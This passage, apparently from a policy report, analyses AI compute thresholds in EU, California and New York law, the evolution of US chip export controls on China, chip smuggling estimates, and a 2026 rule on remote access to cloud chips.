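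Neither threshold has changed, although the largest training runs have grown. If they have kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate, the largest run of November 2026 would use around 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which was five times the compute used for the largest known model in 2023, would then be a fortieth of the largest in 2026. The EU's would have fallen from half to one four-hundredth. The EU presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations match the most advanced ones, which is now unlikely for a model just above the threshold, so more companies have grounds to contest the presumption. The European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it decides such cases.

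The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Whether it should do so depends on the rule's purpose. Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, but would exempt some models that are as dangerous as before.

EU duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Companies already training a model above the threshold in August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but as of November 2026, neither this list nor any fine for breaking these rules appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many companies have notified the Commission, or whether any have successfully contested the presumption. Many of the models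 on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

California also still lacks public evidence on whether a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers the models that cause safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of such incidents, but only from 1 January 2027.

### The shift towards revenue tests

US legislators have added financial tests to keep smaller companies exempt as computation gets cheaper. SB 1047's test was whthe training run cost more than $100 million. At the rate of price decline Epoch AI estimates, the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the bill's compute threshold, would fall from about $520 million in early 2024 to less than $100 million in about 2028. From then on, the cost test would have determined which models the law covered, and developers could have used more compute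 each year without being covered.

SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists changes that legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed all duties for models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which Illinois later adopted.

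New York followed California. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

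Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts, and it shows whether a company can afford the paperwork. But it is a much weaker guide to whether a model is dangerous. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it had anything to sell. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In Illinois it would also be exempt from the audit.

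This arrangement suits a legislature that mainly wants to avoid burdening small businesses. It fits less well with the original argument for compute thresholds, in which the size of a training run mattered because of what the model might be able to do. The compute threshold still applies to every frontier developer, so the revenue test only reduces the duties of some companies with very advanced models.

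California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change either test. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, so only a new law can change the threshold, even if the department finds it out of date.

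## Chip export controls in practice

Laws based on training compute let anyone with enough chips train a large model if they meet certain duties. US export controls are meant to keep advanced chips away from some developers altogether, so they are the largest test so far of the claim that governments can deny access to compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the controls several times since October 2022. The early revisions mostly closed gaps that chip companies and their customers had found in its definitions. From 2025 onwards, the government also changed which chips it wanted to deny.

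### The two limits of October 2022

In the October 2022 rule, BIS said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The rule required a licence for sales to any buyer in China, civilian or military. In the section on chipmaking, BIS explained that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell who would use a product and how. Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a good reason not to.

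A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits:

- **Speed:** 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.
- **Data transfer:** 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip until the H100 replaced it, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, just above the limit. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s, which was exactly the limit for data transfer.

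The data-transfer limit was aimed at large training runs, for which a fast chip with slow connections is less useful than its speed suggests.

BIS also tried to control large collections of weaker chips. It required a licence for certain items destined for a Chinese "supercomputer", which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room with 6,400 square feet of floor. (A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.) This requirement addressed the clustering problem that GAO had described two decades earlier, but it depended on the seller knowing what the buyer would build.

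The chip limits took effect on 21 October, two weeks after BIS announced them. Companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied a year later that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

### How Nvidia kept selling

Nvidia warned investors in August 2022 that new licence requirements put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 as a replacement for the A100. The A800 transferred data at 400 GB/s instead of 600, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the chips' other main specifications were the same or almost the same.

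The A800 still scored 4,992 on speed, above the limit. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both speed and data-transfer rate, so lowering the data-transfer rate was enough to exempt the A800. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The company later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which was more than three times as fast as the A100.

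Slower connections make training less efficient, but developers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that some chips not covered by the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it covered. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Chinese companies had about a year to buy such chips legally, and they could keep using them after BIS extended the rule to cover them.

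This episode suggests that a precise limit lets chip designers work out exactly how much to change. It is weaker evidence that governments cannot deny access to chips, because the US government was not denying access to these particular chips that year.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS removed the data-transfer limit. It kept the speed measure under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and clarified how to calculate it, because companies had complained that the old instructions could produce several answers. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence even if it transferred data slowly. The A800 and H800 exceeded this threshold.

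BIS also set a limit on performance density, because a designer could otherwise have split a fast chip into several slower ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. Officials said this measure would also cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

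The A100 shows how the density limit works. Its main chip covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

If Nvidia split the A100 design into two equal chips, each would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have half the area, so its performance density would still be 6.04 and it would need a licence. Splitting the design into four would avoid the licence requirement, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600. The buyer would then need four times as many chips and connections.

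BIS created a lower tier for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. A chip fell into it if either of these was true:

- its TPP was between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92
- its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92

Exporters could notify BIS before shipping such chips to China, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether the shipment needed a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

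Nvidia again designed a chip to fall outside the controls. The H20 uses a large piece of silicon similar to the H100's, but with much of its computing power disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 are just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so it avoided both tiers.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer between chips, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s | Above the 2022 limits | Above the 2023 limits |
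|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 revision restricted what Chinese companies could buy much more than the 2022 rule had. The H800, sold under the 2022 rule, could do as much arithmetic as an H100, while the H20, sold under the revision, could do only 15% as much. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100. A chip generating text with a language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits inference speed. The controls therefore restricted training more than inference. This difference mattered more from late 2024, when reasoning models increased the need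 for inference compute.

### Memory controls and the Diffusion Rule

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, made this memory in large quantities. BIS aimed to stop Chinese designers such as Huawei from getting the memory for their own AI chips. The rule exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could continue to sell the H20.

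The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, was far broader. The Biden administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied states. The rule required a licence for advanced chips sent to almost anywhere in the world, then divided countries into three groups:

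- **The United States and 18 close allies:** companies could buy chips almost freely.
- **Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates:** each had a default quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.
- **China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo:** the presumption of denial remained.

Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the quota was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s per country. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it. Trusted companies could build larger data centres by joining a programme with security requirements, but American members had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, since a quota on chips would achieve little if someone could train a model in an approved country and send the weights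 to China.

The Diffusion Rule came closer than any other to the general system that compute governance researchers had described. It used access to chips to control where people could develop advanced AI, and rewarded data centres for better security. It also inconvenienced friendly governments, and several countries in the middle group objected strongly, as did Nvidia.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, saying it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule's quotas therefore provide no evidence about whether worldwide licensing would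 have reduced smuggling.

### Changing policy on the H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Under the 2022 definition, about 4,500 H20s in one large room would have counted as a supercomputer, since each can perform about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and commitments that it could no longer use.

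Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was far from the company's best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement over rare earth minerals. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

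The government treated the H20 as a security risk in April and as a way to keep Chinese customers in July. The July argument resembles CSET's case for continued sales, though CSET had wanted to combine those sales with strict controls on chipmaking equipment.

By then, however, the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which the company denied. Selling chips to maintain dependence works only if the buyer's government allows it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from billions of dollars' worth each quarter before April.

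### Case-by-case licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These limits are just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips.

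An H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of an H20. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). BIS wrote in the rule that the change was necessary to secure the national-security benefits of American leadership in AI. In 2022 and 2023, it had cited national security to justify keeping such chips out of China.

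To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- The exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
- They will not use factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
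- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before export.

The rule applies only to products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and exporters must explain any changes to the products' specifications. A chip designed specifically for China, like the A800 or H20, would therefore not benefit.

The quantity limit is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. At 30% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight days. In about 39 days, they could perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. A quota of this size would not keep Chinese developers out of frontier training, even though the chips would be divided among many buyers and mostly used for other purposes.

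The supply conditions could be harder to meet because American AI companies are short of chips. The H200 is also made with the same family of TSMC processes as Nvidia's newer chips, so an exporter might struggle to show that making more H200s for China would not reduce American supply. BIS expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year, though each could cover many chips.

The White House imposed the 25% fee as an import tariff on certain advanced chips. Its proclamation of 14 January exempted chips that would help build up the American technology supply chain, such as those for US data centres. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to covered products not intended for use in the United States.

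TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia could otherwise have shipped them directly to China. But BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. The chips must also pass their tests in the United States. An exporter must therefore bring them into the country, where the tariff applies, before sending them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to tax the chips on import. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies the tariff by the threat that semiconductor imports pose to national security, even though these chips will soon leave the country.

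China's response again limited the effect. Before the rule was in force, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

### Chinese companies outside China

The original rule covered chips sent to China, so a Chinese company could order them for a subsidiary elsewhere. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reports of companies doing this, and of others using data centres abroad. It responded by requiring a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another state under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* described this as a measure against purchases through foreign subsidiaries and branches.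 BIS also began requiring licences for exports to more countries where it saw a risk of diversion.

Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company could hope for a licence to receive H200s in Shanghai, but still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on how the controls apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The controls had covered these subsidiaries since 2023, but to comply, a seller has to find out who ultimately owns the customer. Companies can hide their ownership behind intermediaries, or avoid the controls by renting chips that someone else owns. BIS did not restrict renting directly until November 2026.

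### How many chips got through

No one has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a June 2025 report, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers relied largely on press reports about individual sellers and shipments. These reports may overlap, exaggerate or miss the most careful smugglers, so the width of the range is more informative than the median.

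Industry analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s legally in China in 2024. An H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP, so these would provide as much computing speed as about 150,000 H100s. If most smuggled chips were of the H100's class, the median CNAS estimate implies that smuggling added about as much computing speed as all the H20s. The low estimate implies that it added a fifteenth as much, and the high end of the range implies that it was the main source of new American computing power in China.

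The *Financial Times* instead examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $50,000 to $60,000 per chip, that would be 17,000 to 20,000 chips. This figure doesn't conflict with the CNAS estimate because the newspaper presented it as a minimum based on the deals it had found. Prices in this market also include the smuggler's profit, which makes it hard to estimate the number of chips from their total value.

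Criminal cases provide firmer evidence of smaller amounts:

- **Singapore, February 2025:** prosecutors charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and officials were trying to establish whether that was their final destination.
- **Florida, November 2025:** prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, about 400 A100s got through, and the authorities stopped later shipments of newer chips.
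- **Texas, December 2025:** the Justice Department made public the guilty pleas of a company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand.

The government announced the Texas case on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

At about $30,000 per chip, the Texas scheme involved some 5,000 chips, less than 4% of CNAS's median estimate for a single year. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade, or the estimate is much too high. More prosecutions wouldn't show which is true, because they could mean that smuggling has grown or that the police have got better at finding it.

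In smuggling cases, the chips usually leave the manufacturer through a legal sale, and smugglers lie about who will use them or where they will go next. Customs officers cannot easily tell when a declaration about a server's final user is false, and a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase. The manufacturer also no longer knows where a chip is after the first sale or two. This is why some members of Congress want to require chips to report their location.

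Smuggled chips are less useful than the same number of legal ones. They arrive in irregular batches, without a warranty or official repairs, and often at a higher price. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of matching chips in one place. But a company can run a trained model for customers on scattered groups of chips, so smuggling probably weakens the controls' effect on inference more than their effect on the largest training runs.

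### Effects on Chinese AI

The clearest sign that export controls had an effect is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that, in March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to publicise their machines. The gap also reflects American companies' far larger investment in data centres, which they might have made without any controls.

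Chinese developers have complained about a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting such a specific weakness in a technical paper, although companies may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product or to ask for government help. These statements suggest that the company could not buy all the chips it wanted, despite smuggling.

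The effect on models is smaller. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to eight months behind closed ones. Chinese companies had by then released many of the best open-weight models, though AISI was not comparing countries.

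Epoch AI's growth estimate makes it possible to compare the two gaps. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a fifth as much compute as the leaders would train at the scale they had reached a year earlier. An average lag of seven months corresponds to only about a 2.6-fold difference:

5<sup>7/12</sup> ≈ 2.6

Chinese developers have therefore done better than the difference in total compute would suggest. They may have concentrated more of their chips on a few models, used them more efficiently, learned from the published work and outputs of American models, or had access to rented and smuggled chips missing from the dataset. Benchmarks may also make their models look closer to the frontier than they are in everyday use. Each explanation has different implications for export controls, and the lag alone isn't enough to determine which are correct.

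A lag in the best model is also a poor measure of how widely companies can use AI. The shortage of compute for serving users, which the American Enterprise Institute emphasised, could grow even if the models caught up.

### Success, failure or a boost to Chinese chipmakers

Supporters can argue that the controls worked whenever the government enforced a clear limit. Chinese companies switched from the H800 to the H20, which has less than a sixth of its speed, and the leading Chinese laboratory blamed its difficulties on the ban. Smuggling may have reduced the effect, but buyers would not pay smugglers if they could easily get enough chips elsewhere. On this view, most of the disappointing results come from gaps the government left open for a year or more and from its later decision to allow sales again.

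Critics can reply that the controls have to be judged by their purpose, which for BIS was to limit China's ability to develop AI for military use. A seven-month delay is short compared with the time an army needs to adopt a new technology, and a military project would probably get priority over commercial users for the country's chips. If Chinese developers can stay within a year of the frontier while using older, slower, rented or smuggled chips, then the US government has raised their costs without much limiting what they can develop.

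A third view is that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. BIS heard this objection early, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products that the rule excluded. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and was trying to keep them focused. China's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 supports the objection to some extent, since its government seemed willing to accept a shortage to create demand for domestic chips. But the controls also denied Chinese chipmakers equipment and memory, so they could increase demand for Chinese chips while reducing the number that factories could produce.

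China's refusals also make it harder to attribute the current shortage to the controls. Chinese companies lacked A100s in late 2022 because the US government had banned their export to China, but in late 2025 they were buying few H20s even though Nvidia could sell them. Beijing might have made the same choice without export controls, but several sudden changes in American policy had given it a good reason not to rely on Nvidia.

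Better data could settle much of this disagreement, especially a count of the AI chips available to Chinese companies, divided into legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic products and chips rented abroad. If the total were small and mostly legal, the controls would have worked as intended. A large share of smuggled or rented chips would show that the US government could restrict sales but could not stop Chinese companies from getting access to the chips.

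Chip prices would also help show how well the controls work. If an H100 cost much more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, that would mean the controls were making chips scarce. A small difference would mean either that smugglers could meet the demand or that Chinese companies no longer wanted the chip. Comparing the price with the number sold would distinguish between the two.

Researchers would need to know how many working AI chips Chinese factories made each year, and where the memory in them came from, to test whether the controls sped up Chinese production. Rising sales would not be enough, because a company could be using up foreign parts it had stockpiled before the rules changed. Researchers would also need to estimate how much China would have produced under its earlier plans for self-sufficiency. This figure is the hardest to obtain, and the two CSIS studies disagree on it.

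## Cloud providers and remote access to chips

While the US government tightened its controls on chip sales, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. Researchers had suggested for years that the companies renting out chips could help enforce rules on AI. A cloud provider owns the hardware, bills customers for using it and can cut them off at once. One provider also has influence over many customers whom a regulator would otherwise have to find one by one. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues hoped in 2020 that data centre operators could spread a common way of counting compute.

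### Know-your-customer checks for compute

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a policy modeled on the rules that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. The US government would set a compute threshold and update it as the largest training runs grew. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers.

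Egan and Heim wanted to give the government early warning of large training runs and to close the gap in the export controls. They argued that control over rented compute could be more precise than control over chip sales. An exported chip keeps working for years, whatever its owner does with it, but a provider can limit how many chips a customer uses and suspend access at any time. A Chinese company that rents chips might therefore be a smaller risk than one that owns them, but only if the provider knows who the customer is and is willing to cut it off. In 2023, US law didn't require providers to identify their customers.

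*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, proposed four roles for cloud providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by refusing or suspending service. It argued that providers could do much of this with information they already had from billing customers and running data centres.

| Question | What a provider can tell without inspecting the customer's work |
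|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, address and payment details, but not always the owner behind them |
| How much compute did it use? | An upper limit, from the number of chips and the hours rented |
| Was it training a model or serving users? | Often, from network traffic and how steadily the chips ran |
| What can the model do, and what is it for? | Very little, because this depends on the data, the code and the model itself |

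For example, suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. At full theoretical speed, the chips could perform

14.4 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The provider can be sure that the customer did not pass California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations using these chips alone. The customer may have passed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, since the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 30% utilisation. To tell, the provider would also have to know whether the customer ran one large training job or a hundred small experiments.

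A customer could also train a model for a month with one provider, then move the weights to another and continue. Neither provider would see the total compute used, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. The scheme adds little where developers own their chips, as many of the largest do, because a company such as Google would be reporting on itself.

### The proposed cloud rule of 2024

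Executive Order 14110 placed duties on developers and also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined such models, the order used the same thresholds as for developers.

The department published its proposal in January 2024. It would have required American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and report relevant training runs within 15 days. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump had issued in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers.

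The proposal would have given the government information, but a Chinese company could still have rented the chips unless the department took further action. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not the basis for the identity checks.

### Why export controls missed rented chips

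Export law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not covered, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

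BIS moved away from this position gradually. In October 2023 it required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company would use remotely in someone else's data centre. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about data centres that trained AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS called such training a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The warning did not rule out ordinary commercial rentals.

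Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control access to chips over a network. Lawler told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported it, apparently because officials thought they needed the additional authority.

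### The November 2026 rule

BIS then acted without the new law, releasing its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Under the main provision, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that gives "covered companies" access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

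A data centre operator can need a licence even if it imports nothing. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought its servers in 2024 and now accepts a Chinese customer whose use exceeds the limit. BIS counts this change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, although nobody has moved a server. BIS thereby applies a law about goods to what is in practice a service.

Operators who were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant volume". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must have a licence by then, not just have applied for one. Those who continue without one risk "future export restrictions", which would most affect operators who want to buy more American chips.

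The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A supplier might therefore need a licence to provide a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not in Virginia. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required American providers to identify such a customer.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator exceeds the limit with

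12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, these need just under one megawatt, not counting cooling. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. National Law Review calculated how many units of other hardware would exceed the limit:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
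|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The limit, equivalent to about 757 H100s, is much too low for frontier training. That many chips would need about 37 years to supply the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But the limit applies to the chips' combined speed, not to how long a customer uses them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. It used 2,048 of them, well over the limit, but 757 could have supplied the same chip-hours in about five months. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024.

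BIS adds up the compute that covered companies can use across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not make clear whether BIS also adds up the use of separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same operator, they would have access to 1.58 million TPP each and 15.8 million together.

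A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unaffiliated operators. Slow connections between the sites would make this a poor way to train one large model, but the company could run copies of a finished model at each site. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, as earlier controls did.

### Who has to know the user

BIS expects a chip seller to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask questions, whereas under an ordinary knowledge requirement they might be safer not knowing.

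The checks also cover the customer's customers. A Singaporean company that rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese company counts as providing compute to the Chinese company, and so does one that only supplies it with models. Sellers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

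The November rule is a know-your-customer scheme, but with a narrower purpose than Egan and Heim's. They wanted governments to learn about frontier training by anyone, including American companies. The rule only requires a data centre to find out whether its customers have ties to covered countries. If an American developer rented 100,000 chips abroad for a dangerous project, the rule would not require the provider to ask what the project was.

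### Destinations, exemptions and the end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including each product's TPP and quantity, the parties and their parent companies, and the final destination.

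This exemption applies only to the country requirement. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia does not need a licence under that requirement to receive chips there, but it is still subject to the limit of 12 million TPP for covered companies.

The data centre limit has its own exemption, for compute used only by "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products or content for businesses such as online shops and social media companies. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images or software. Compliance is hard to check from outside because the same chip can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. Monitoring network traffic might reveal the change, but the operator would have to look for it.

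The November rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licensing and control on the weights of advanced models. A company in an unrestricted country might therefore train a model and send the weights to China without a licence for the weights. The new rule partly closes this gap by including compute for customers who supply models to covered companies in a data centre's limit.

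### A dispute about the past

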